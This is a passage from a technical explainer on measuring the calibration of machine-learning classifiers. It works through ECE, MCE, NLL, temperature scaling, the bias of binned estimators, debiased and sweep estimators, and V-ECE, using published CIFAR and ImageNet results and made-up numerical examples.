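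They recommend using several weightings because no single one can represent every user. A Murphy diagram shows beforehand whether the choice of weighting affects the ranking. For the flare forecasts, ASSA does not rank ahead of NOAA under any weighting, but the order of ASSA and MCSTAT depends on how much weight is given to users who act at low probabilities.

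## A 110-layer image classifier: expected calibration error and negative log-likelihood

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained several classifiers on 45,000 of these photographs and tested them on 10,000 others. The classifiers included LeNet-5, a five-layer design from 1998, and ResNet-110, a 110-layer design that was close to the state of the art. ResNet-110 made far fewer mistakes than LeNet-5, but its confidence was much too high. This was surprising because a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks.

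The paper made binned ECE the standard measure of calibration in deep learning. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht had proposed it two years earlier, but *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) credits Guo and colleagues with starting the line of research that relies on it. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, call binned ECE "almost certainly the most used calibration metric in the literature".

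### Computing ECE and MCE

With 100 classes, a full check of calibration would have to cover 100 probabilities per image. Binned ECE uses only the confidence, and treats "the predicted class is correct" as the event. It sorts the n test images into M bins of equal width by confidence. For the nₘ images in bin m, acc(m) is the share of correct predictions and conf(m) is the average confidence. Then

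ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) |acc(m) − conf(m)|.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) uses the same bins but keeps only the largest gap:

MCE = maxₘ |acc(m) − conf(m)|.

Here is a made-up classifier with 100 test images and four bins:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.25–0.50 | 16 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
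| 0.50–0.75 | 20 | 0.65 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.75–1 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

ECE is 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.138. Most of it comes from the last bin, which holds 60% of the images. MCE is 0.30, the gap in the first bin, and is based on only four images. If one more of those four predictions had been wrong, MCE would have halved to 0.15, while ECE would have fallen only to 0.128.

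The classifier's average confidence over all images is 0.772 and its accuracy is 0.69, a difference of 0.082. ECE is larger because the classifier is underconfident in the two lower bins and overconfident in the two upper ones, and ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's error, so these errors don't cancel. Binned ECE can still differ considerably from the true calibration error, because errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel and chance differences between confidence and accuracy add to the total.

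### Two networks in two orders

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. These are their results for CIFAR-100:

| Network | Error | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 1.664 |
| ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.498 |

LeNet-5 is better on ECE, and ResNet-110 is better on NLL and error. Neither order is a mistake, because the measures describe different things.

ECE measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. ResNet-110 is right on 72.2% of the images. If it is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is 16.5 points higher, about 88.7%. A user who accepts every label with a confidence above 90% would expect fewer than one in ten to be wrong, but the actual share would be higher. LeNet-5 is wrong much more often, but its lower confidence reflects this.

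NLL depends on the probability a model assigns to the true class. The geometric mean of this probability is 22.4% for ResNet-110 and 18.9% for LeNet-5. Overconfidence raises ResNet-110's NLL because, when the model is wrong, it assigns very little probability to the true class. Its NLL is still lower than LeNet-5's because it separates the classes much better.

NLL is the better guide for choosing between the two networks as they stand, since it is a proper score. But an NLL of 1.498 does not by itself show that ResNet-110 is overconfident. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defends separate calibration measures because developers already train networks on a proper score, yet the resulting probabilities are often miscalibrated.

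### Dividing the logits by a temperature

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number T:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. A higher temperature lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted class and the error rate stay the same. Someone who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

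Guo and colleagues chose the T that gave the lowest NLL on 5,000 held-out images. This search is easy because NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. At the best T, the average NLL on the held-out images equals the average entropy of the predicted distributions, which is the expected NLL if the predicted probabilities are correct. An overconfident network's NLL is higher than its average entropy, and raising T closes the gap.

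Fitting the temperature T fails if the network makes no errors on the held-out images, because NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero and every prediction approaches certainty. This is most likely with a small held-out set, where the absence of errors may be luck. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1, so that scaling never makes the network more confident.

They also trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no events vary too much or too little. The method is now an option in scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library.

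On ResNet-110, temperature scaling cuts ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and NLL from 1.498 to 1.044. LeNet-5 improves much less, with ECE falling from 4.85% to 2.02% and NLL from 1.664 to 1.656. LeNet-5 had the lower ECE before scaling, but fitting the temperature, a single parameter, takes a fraction of a second and puts ResNet-110 ahead on all three measures.

### A low ECE at the cost of accuracy

Guo and colleagues tried several other ways to recalibrate ResNet-110:

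| Method | ECE | NLL | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 1.498 | 27.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 1.044 | 27.83% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 1.438 | 34.78% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 1.207 | 28.41% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 2.564 | 38.77% |

For each class, histogram binning sorts the held-out images into bins by their predicted probability of that class, and replaces the probability with the share of images in the bin that belong to the class. It then rescales each image's 100 new values to sum to 1. This can change the prediction. For example, if the network gives "maple" 0.48 and "oak" 0.42, but the replacement values are 0.30 and 0.35, the prediction changes from maple to oak. With only about 50 held-out images per class, many of the replacement values are rough, and the classification error rises by seven percentage points.

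On ECE alone, histogram binning looks almost as good as temperature scaling. NLL shows that it brings hardly any improvement over the original network.

Isotonic regression, which uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm from the previous section, does less damage to the predictions. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a 100 × 100 matrix and adds 100 offsets. It therefore fits 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images, and the result is worse than no recalibration. Later researchers made matrix scaling competitive by penalising large parameters, but Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only such linear method that can never change a prediction.

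The drop in accuracy at least reveals a problem with histogram binning. Chidambaram and Ge constructed a method that leaves accuracy unchanged. It keeps every predicted class but replaces every confidence with the same number, the network's accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. They tested it with a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

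| Vision transformer | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 |

Giving every prediction the same confidence yields by far the best ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it doesn't distinguish doubtful predictions from reliable ones, and NLL more than doubles. This is forecaster A's strategy from the first section, applied to whether the classifier is right. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and measures like ECE, and they recommend always adding a proper score. Guo and colleagues measured NLL but reported it only in their supplement.

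### The largest gap on a small test set

The worst bin, which determines MCE, often contains very few cases, although MCE seems attractive for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. Guo and colleagues also tested a network that sorts sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive (the SST Fine Grained dataset). Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 6.71% to 2.56% and its NLL from 1.148 to 1.117, but its MCE rose from 27.85% to 44.75%.

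The two measures together limit how many sentences can be in the worst bin. The bin contributes its share of the test set times 44.75% to ECE, which totals 2.56%. Its share is therefore at most 5.7%, or 126 of the 2,210 test sentences, and it could be a handful. Temperature scaling lowers or raises all the confidences, which moves sentences between bins and can leave a few from a large bin almost alone in a new one.

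A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, is a more extreme case. After recalibration with one of the binning methods, its ECE is 0.54% and its MCE is 72.64%. By the same calculation, the worst bin holds at most 74 of the 10,000 test images. Guo and colleagues warn that MCE is very sensitive to the choice of bins and unsuitable for small test sets. An MCE is hardly worth reporting without the number of cases in the worst bin.

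### Why NLL rose while the error fell

Guo and colleagues tracked NLL and error on the test images for a version of ResNet-110 that randomly skips layers during training. Both measures improved sharply when the team lowered the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). For the rest of the training, test error fell from 29% to 27% but test NLL got worse, even though training reduces NLL on the training images.

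Made-up probabilities show how this is possible. Suppose that at first the network gives the true class 0.85 when it is right and 0.05 when it is wrong. With 29% errors, its NLL is

0.71 × 0.163 + 0.29 × 2.996 = 0.98.

Later it gives the true class 0.95 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. With 27% errors, its NLL is

0.73 × 0.051 + 0.27 × 4.605 = 1.28.

The network makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake costs much more.

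In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) observed this pattern in a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They plotted test NLL separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. Late in training, NLL kept falling for the correctly classified images, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The predicted distributions became more concentrated in both groups.

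The cause is the same property that breaks temperature scaling on a held-out set without errors. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, it can always reduce training NLL further by making all its logits larger, which is equivalent to lowering T. Training therefore keeps raising its confidence, which is justified on the training images, where every prediction is correct, but not on new ones. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the last layer's weights grew as the network became miscalibrated, which fits this explanation.

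*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) describes the same process in terms of ECE. In its experiments, networks were nearly always well calibrated on their own training images, and ECE on test images was at most about the difference between test error and training error. This bound is empirical, and most of the experiments in the main paper only involve telling cars from trucks. Still, it suggests why LeNet-5 is so well calibrated. A five-layer network probably can't memorise 45,000 images, so its training error stays closer to its test error.

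Temperature scaling undoes much of the damage to the network's probabilities without reducing accuracy, so Guo and colleagues seem too pessimistic in concluding that the network gains accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Splitting NLL into parts, as in the previous section, is more useful. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits it into calibration error, which is the miscalibration term, and refinement error (uncertainty minus discrimination), which no recalibration can remove. Late in training, calibration error can rise faster than refinement error falls.

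The reduction in NLL from temperature scaling estimates the calibration error. It is 0.454 for ResNet-110, or 30% of the total NLL, and 0.008 for LeNet-5, or 0.5%. Ferrer and Ramos call this reduction calibration loss and prefer it to ECE as a diagnostic because it directly measures how much a developer would gain by recalibrating. Apart from chance variation, it understates the calibration error, since a more flexible correction might remove more.

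### Comparing networks before and after scaling

If calibration error is so easy to remove, it can distort a comparison between networks. Guo and colleagues' figures for four networks on CIFAR-100 contain two examples:

| Network | NLL before scaling | NLL after scaling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | 1.013 | 0.903 | 26.45% |
| ResNet-110 with skipped layers | 1.116 | 0.861 | 24.91% |
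| Wide ResNet-32 | 1.343 | 1.057 | 28.00% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.498 | 1.044 | 27.83% |

DenseNet-40 has the best NLL before scaling and the second best after it. The last two networks also swap places, though the difference between them after scaling is small enough to be due to chance. After scaling, the order by NLL is the same as the order by error.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should compare NLL only at each model's best temperature. They studied ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. On ImageNet, also averaging over altered copies of each test image, such as mirrored or cropped ones, made an ensemble's NLL worse without temperature scaling and better with it. At their best temperatures, ordinary networks also caught up with several Bayesian methods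 that people use to get better uncertainty estimates, because much of those methods' apparent advantage had come from a better temperature.

Fitting T on the same test images used to calculate the score would make the score look slightly better than it should. Ashukha and colleagues therefore split the test set into two random halves, fit T on each half and calculate NLL on the other. They repeat this five times and average the results.

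The recommendation is right for comparing methods, as long as whoever uses the model can recalibrate it. A hospital that buys a finished classifier and has no labelled images of its own can't correct the calibration error, so it should compare NLL without scaling. A temperature fitted on one kind of image may also be wrong for another. Scaled NLL also adds less to what accuracy already shows. Across the models in the study, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before scaling and above 0.95 after it.

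### Choosing when to stop training

The same question arises within a single training run, where developers commonly keep the version of the network from the epoch with the lowest NLL on held-out data. If NLL rises after that epoch only because of overconfidence, they keep a version that has not finished learning to separate the classes.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that choosing the epoch with the lowest ECE improved calibration but gave a significantly higher test error. This is consistent with Carrell and colleagues' observation that ECE was below 5% early in training, when the test error was still above 20%.

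Berta and colleagues instead fit the temperature T on the held-out data after every epoch and keep the version with the lowest NLL after scaling. They justify this with a simple model in which the inputs of two classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and a linear classifier separates them. The classifier's refinement error depends only on the direction of its weight vector, and temperature scaling changes only the vector's length, which determines the classifier's confidence. One can therefore look for the best direction during training and correct the length at the end.

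They trained each of two network types ten times on CIFAR-100 and applied temperature scaling to the chosen version in every case. The new rule reduced average test NLL from 1.015 to 0.983 for an 18-layer ResNet and from 0.798 to 0.771 for a wider network. These reductions of about 3% are larger than the variation between runs, but accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. On photographs of house numbers, the rule made almost no difference.

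The effect can be larger when many training labels are wrong. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the images. Without temperature scaling, NLL got much worse early in training. With scaling, it followed the error much more closely. The largest improvements, however, came from combining temperature scaling with averaging over several networks or epochs.

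The rule needs enough held-out data because it uses the same images to fit T and to choose the epoch. Berta and colleagues also tested it on tabular datasets. It helped on most of those with at least 10,000 rows, but the results on small ones were noisier and less clear.

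## A simulated classifier with no calibration error: how far the binned estimate is off

After temperature scaling, ResNet-110 had a binned ECE of 1.26% on 10,000 test images, but its true calibration error could be higher or lower. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated classifiers with a known true calibration error and measured how far each estimator was from it in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*.

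### Building the simulation

The simulation is based on the published outputs of ten networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Binned ECE depends only on confidence and correctness, so two fitted curves are enough to imitate a network. A beta distribution, which is a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, describes how often each confidence occurs. A rising calibration curve gives the accuracy at each confidence.

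Together the two curves determine the true calibration error. To simulate a test set of n images, the team drew n confidences from the first curve and made each prediction correct with the probability given by the second. They applied every estimator to the simulated test set and repeated the whole process 1,000 times. An estimator's bias is its average result minus the true error. Replacing the second curve with the diagonal gives a perfectly calibrated classifier that is otherwise like the real network.

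The simulated classifiers are realistic but not exact copies of the real networks. Roelofs and colleagues measure calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than the usual average of absolute gaps. On this measure, the ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 has a binned error of 6.7% on the real data and averages 8.4% in the simulation. For the four CIFAR-100 networks, the simulated figures are 1.4 to 3.4 points lower than the real ones.

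### Why a perfect classifier scores above zero

Suppose that a bin holds m images and that each prediction in it is correct with probability p. The observed accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, this chance variation is the whole gap between accuracy and confidence. Binned ECE takes its absolute value, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about

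√(2p(1 − p)/(πm)).

Gaps in different bins can't cancel, so the expected ECE is the average of these values. With p(1 − p) = 0.16, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%, and equally full bins, a perfect classifier gets these scores:

| Test images | 5 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2% | 5.5% | 10.1% |
| 1,500 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| 15,000 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Halving the score takes four times as many images. For 10,000 images and 15 bins the formula gives 1.2%, so much of the 1.26% measured for ResNet-110 could be noise. (The comparison is rough, because the bins in that experiment were not equally full.)

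*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives an exact formula for the expected value of the squared version of binned ECE when a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K bins and n cases, the expected value is K/(6n) times a factor that is almost exactly 1 unless n is small. For 15 bins and 1,500 cases, the square root of this value is 4.1%.

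More data does not remove the error in the binned estimate if the number of bins grows at the same rate. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that if the bins become narrower while the number of cases in each stays bounded, the expected ECE of a perfect model stays above a fixed positive number. With ten cases per bin and p(1 − p) = 0.16, the expected ECE is about 10% however large the test set is.

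The noise also depends on accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows for the squared error. Suppose two classifiers are perfectly calibrated, one with confidences close to 95% and the other close to 70%. With 1,500 images and 15 equally full bins, the binned ECE is about 1.7% for the first and about 3.7% for the second. Ranking them by binned ECE would favor the more accurate classifier, although neither has any calibration error.

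Resampling the test set shows how much the estimate varies but does not reveal this bias, which is usually much larger than the variation. In the example with 1,500 images and 15 bins, the standard deviation of ECE is about 0.6 points, so the average score of 3.2% is about five standard deviations above the true value of zero. This is why Roelofs and colleagues concentrate on bias. They found that the variance falls as the test set grows but has no clear relation to the number of bins.

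### Errors that cancel within a bin

Binned ECE can also be far too low. An example in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* has 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right. With ten equal-width bins, they all fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The average confidence in that bin is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.3%. Separating the two groups would give gaps of 0.52 and 0.42, and an ECE of 46.5%.

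Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel when averaged. No matter how narrow the bins are, some model has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

They also looked for this effect in a real ImageNet classifier, VGG16. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 others to set the bin boundaries, and measured the root-mean-square calibration error on the remaining 25,000. The estimate was about 2% with 15 bins and higher with more bins, and they conclude that the real error is at least twice as large as the 15-bin estimate. However, adding bins also raises the estimate by adding noise. With 25,000 images, 100 bins and p(1 − p) = 0.16, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an estimated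 error of about 2.5%. A rise is therefore evidence of cancellation only if it is larger than noise would produce.

### How many bins, and which kind

Wide bins hide errors and narrow bins add noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put a limit on both effects. They assume that the calibration curve is nowhere steeper than some number L. For B equal-width bins and n cases, the expected distance between binned ECE and the true calibration error is then at most

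(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/n).

The first term comes from averaging within bins and the second from chance. Their sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n. It then shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. Some other methods would converge faster if the calibration curve were smoother, but binning would not.

The formula gives a worst-case bound, which is too loose for choosing the number of bins in practice. With L = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is smallest at 49 bins, where it still allows an error of 12 percentage points. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the best number of bins also grew with the size of the test set, but it depended on the classifier too. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, it was four or fewer at every size they tried, because there was no calibration error to detect with narrower bins.

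They also recommend bins with equal numbers of images, which gave less bias than bins of equal width for every binned estimator and all three image collections. Equal-width bins do worse because the networks are so confident that most images fall in the top bin. The beta distribution fitted to the ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 puts about 93% of the images in the top of 15 equal-width bins. In a test set of 200 images, that leaves only about 13 for the other fourteen bins, so the accuracies there are almost pure noise. The advantage of equal-count bins was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out.

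*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* found that equal-count bins also give more stable rankings of recalibration methods. When it ranked methods for a wide residual network with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins, neither of which is high. When it ranked eight methods under 32 variants of the measure, which differed in the type of bin and four other choices, six methods came first at least once. A weakness of equal-count bins is that they can cover a very wide range of confidences where predictions are sparse, so errors are more likely to cancel there.

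### How much data it takes to detect miscalibration

Because even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a measured ECE above zero, we have to compare a measured ECE with the scores that such classifiers get. With 1,500 images and 15 bins, as above, these scores average 3.2%, and about one in twenty is above 4.2%. A classifier that is overconfident by two percentage points in every bin averages 3.6% and exceeds 4.2% on only about one test set in five, so we would usually fail to detect its overconfidence. With 15,000 images, perfectly calibrated classifiers rarely score above 1.3%, while the overconfident one averages 2.1%, so its overconfidence is easy to detect.

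Roelofs and colleagues ran a similar test with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 and calibration curves of different shapes. When they allowed false alarms for 5% of perfectly calibrated classifiers, they needed more than 10,000 images to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 images, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

A simpler check, comparing average confidence with accuracy over all images, can be more sensitive if the error always has the same sign. In the example with 1,500 images, it would detect the overconfidence in about three test sets in five. It would miss a classifier whose overconfidence and underconfidence balance out.

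Some training methods include the calibration error in the training loss and calculate it on batches of 128 images. With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an estimated calibration error of about 11% on such a batch. Roelofs and colleagues consider this approach potentially flawed for batches of fewer than about 1,000 images.

### Subtracting the expected noise

If we know how large the noise should be, we can subtract it. Two papers in meteorology, by Bröcker and by Ferro and Fricker, proposed this in 2012 for the squared calibration error, and Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning. The debiased estimator works as follows:

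1. Sort the predictions into bins and calculate the average confidence c and the accuracy a in each.
2. Square the gap between c and a.
3. Subtract a(1 − a)/(m − 1), where m is the number of cases in the bin.
4. Average the results, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

The amount subtracted is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p)/m, the average squared gap that chance alone produces. For a bin of 100 images with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.75, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0019, so we should expect about three quarters of the squared gap from chance alone. If the accuracy were 0.78, the corrected value would be negative. Negative values are necessary because the corrected values for a perfectly calibrated classifier must average to zero.

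Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the number of bins B for the ordinary estimator, but only with the square root of B for the debiased one. The ordinary estimator adds up a positive bias from every bin. Debiasing leaves only random errors, which partly cancel across bins.

The correction makes narrower bins practical, though it doesn't remove cancellation within bins. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) studies a statistic of this kind whose distribution approaches a normal distribution, so a margin of error can be calculated. If the calibration curve's slope is bounded, the remaining bias in the squared error falls with the inverse square of the number of bins.

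There is no such simple formula for the usual ECE with absolute gaps, so Kumar and colleagues estimate its bias by simulation. They draw a new accuracy for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, recalculate ECE, and repeat this many times. They take the average increase over the original ECE as the bias and subtract it. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this brought estimates from small samples much closer to the binned ECE of the full dataset. However, it corrects too little when the classifier has almost no calibration error, because the observed accuracies already contain one round of noise and the simulation adds a second. With no calibration error at all, a second round of the same size raises the average gap by a factor of only √2, so the method removes about 41% of the bias. It would reduce the score of 3.2% in the earlier example to 1.9%.

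### Adding bins until the accuracy falls

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different solution, the sweep estimator, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It relies on the same assumption as the CORP diagrams for the flare forecasts, that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If accuracy is lower in one bin than in the bin before it, the bins are probably too small.

The algorithm starts with two bins holding equal numbers of cases and checks that accuracy doesn't fall from the first to the second. It then tries three bins, four bins and so on until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, and calculates the calibration error with the previous number of bins.

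For example, the six made-up days from the section on solar flares had outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, in order of stated probability. With two bins of three days, the frequency of flares is 1/3 in both, which is allowed. With three bins of two days, the frequencies are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The second frequency is lower than the first, so the algorithm returns to two bins. The average stated probabilities in those two bins are 0.217 and 0.617, so their gaps from 1/3 are 0.117 and 0.283. The root mean square of these gaps is 0.217.

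In the simulations based on the ten networks, the sweep estimator's average absolute bias was about 30% smaller than the debiased estimator's. For perfectly calibrated classifiers the debiased estimator was better, because four or fewer bins would have been best and the sweep often chose more. Both were better than ordinary binned ECE. A third alternative, which smooths the data instead of binning them, had the least bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers but by far the most for those based on the networks, so testing an estimator only on perfectly calibrated classifiers can be very misleading.

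Bias can also lead a developer to choose the wrong recalibration method. For each of the ten real networks, the team selected among histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Ordinary binned ECE led to the right choice for three networks, and the sweep estimator did so for seven. Choosing at random would also be right for about three networks in ten, so binned ECE was of no apparent use.

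The result for the sweep estimator is less certain. The true calibration error of a real network is unknown, so "right" here means the choice suggested by smooth curves fitted to the data. These curves always rise, as the sweep estimator assumes, which may favour it. The sample of ten networks is also small.

### Measuring the loss that recalibration saves

Under a proper score, as in the two previous sections, the calibration error is the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to other measures, including the absolute gap. No single proper score gives the average absolute gap, so V-ECE uses a different proper score for each stated probability.

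For a yes-or-no event with stated probability q and outcome y, the method is simple:

1. Divide the test cases into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function on four parts and apply it to the fifth.
3. For each case in the fifth part, record y − q if the function raises the probability, and q − y if it lowers it.
4. Repeat this for the other parts and average all the recorded values.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.80 to 100 days and it rains on 70 of them. A recalibration function that lowers 0.80 to 0.74 moves it in the right direction, but not far enough. The 70 wet days contribute −0.20 each and the 30 dry days contribute 0.80 each, so the average is 0.10, which equals the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency of 0.70. A function that raised 0.80 to 0.82 would reverse the signs and give −0.10. Only the direction of the change matters, and the function is most likely to get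 it wrong where the gap is small and the mistake has little effect on the estimate.

A wrong direction can only reduce the expected result, so on average V-ECE is at most the true calibration error. This holds only because the function is evaluated on cases it was not fitted to. If it were evaluated on the same cases, it could fit their noise and produce a calibration error for a perfectly calibrated model, as binned ECE does. When the final estimate is negative, Berta and colleagues replace it with zero, which weakens the guarantee slightly but always brings that estimate closer to the true value.

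No estimator of the absolute calibration error can be unbiased in every case. For example, if a model always predicts 0.5 for an event with true probability θ, its calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, which has a kink at 0.5. The expected value of any estimator based on n outcomes is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials have no kinks, so this expected value cannot equal the calibration error for every θ.

### Testing V-ECE against other estimators

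To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues used 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers trained on tabular data. For each classifier, they fitted a separate model relating its predicted probabilities to real outcomes. They then drew new outcomes from that model, so they knew the true calibration error. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases.

The comparison included 17 estimators for yes-or-no events and 5 for more than two classes, counting several versions of V-ECE with different recalibration functions. The default version applies temperature scaling and then corrects the result with decision trees. The table below shows some of the results for the absolute calibration error of the yes-or-no classifiers. Its first column is the sum of the estimation errors divided by the sum of the true calibration errors.

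| Estimator | Relative error | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Estimates above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| Binned ECE, equal-count | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| Binned ECE, equal-width | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| Kernel smoothing | 88% | 2.20 | 97% |

A version of V-ECE with a simple three-parameter recalibration function was slightly more accurate than the default. For the squared calibration error, the paper's main text puts V-ECE ahead of the debiased estimator, but an appendix table shows the debiased estimator marginally ahead, with no significant difference, so it seems safest to treat the two as equal.

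With three or more classes, the advantage is much clearer. The default version had a relative error of 26% for the absolute calibration error, against 37% for the next-best version of V-ECE and 111% for kernel smoothing, the only competitor that was not a version of V-ECE. The default version's estimates were still too low, with a median of 70% of the true value. For the squared calibration error, the median was only 34%, because that estimate depends on the size of the recalibration function's correction as well as its direction.

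Equal-width binned ECE was better than V-ECE at ranking binary classifiers. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight classifiers for each dataset by absolute calibration error, the correlation with the true order was 0.79 for binned ECE and 0.66 for V-ECE. Binned ECE picked out the best-calibrated classifier in 59% of cases and V-ECE in 32%. Berta and colleagues explain that a bias shared by all the classifiers does not change their order. Ranking by binned ECE probably works best when the classifiers have similar accuracy, since the noise depends on accuracy. With more than two classes, V-ECE gave the best rankings.

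The comparison did not include the sweep estimator or any image or text data, and many of the yes-or-no classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 1.2%. V-ECE is much slower than binning, but 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop is unlikely to matter for an evaluation. V-ECE still seems the better choice for a single calibration figure, especially with more than two classes. A V-ECE well above zero is much stronger evidence of miscalibration than a binned ECE of the same size.

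## Two nearly identical predictors: why calibration error can jump, and what can be measured instead

The estimators in the previous section all estimate the true calibration error, but this error can change abruptly when the predictions hardly change. Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b, which occur equally often. The outcome is always 1 for a and always 0 for b. One predictor gives both inputs a probability of 0.5. It is calibrated, because half of the cases with that prediction have outcome 1. A second predictor gives 0.51 to a and 0.49 to b. Every case at 0.51 has outcome 1 and every case at 0.49 has outcome 0, so its calibration error is 0.49.

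Predictions of 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε have a calibration error of 0.5 − ε. The error approaches one half as ε shrinks, but it is zero when ε is zero. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* to argue that the true calibration error can greatly overstate how far a predictor is from being calibrated.

| Measure | 0.5 for both | 0.51 and 0.49 |
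|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 10 bins | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 15 bins | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.2401 |
| Brier: miscalibration | 0 | 0.2401 |
| Brier: discrimination | 0 | 0.25 |

Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two predictions. With 15 bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and their errors cancel. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 cases from this example, with predictions about 0.0001 on either side of 0.5, and computed binned ECE with every number of bins from 1 to 100. It kept switching between about 0 and about 0.5. The switching would remain with unlimited data, so it is not sampling error.

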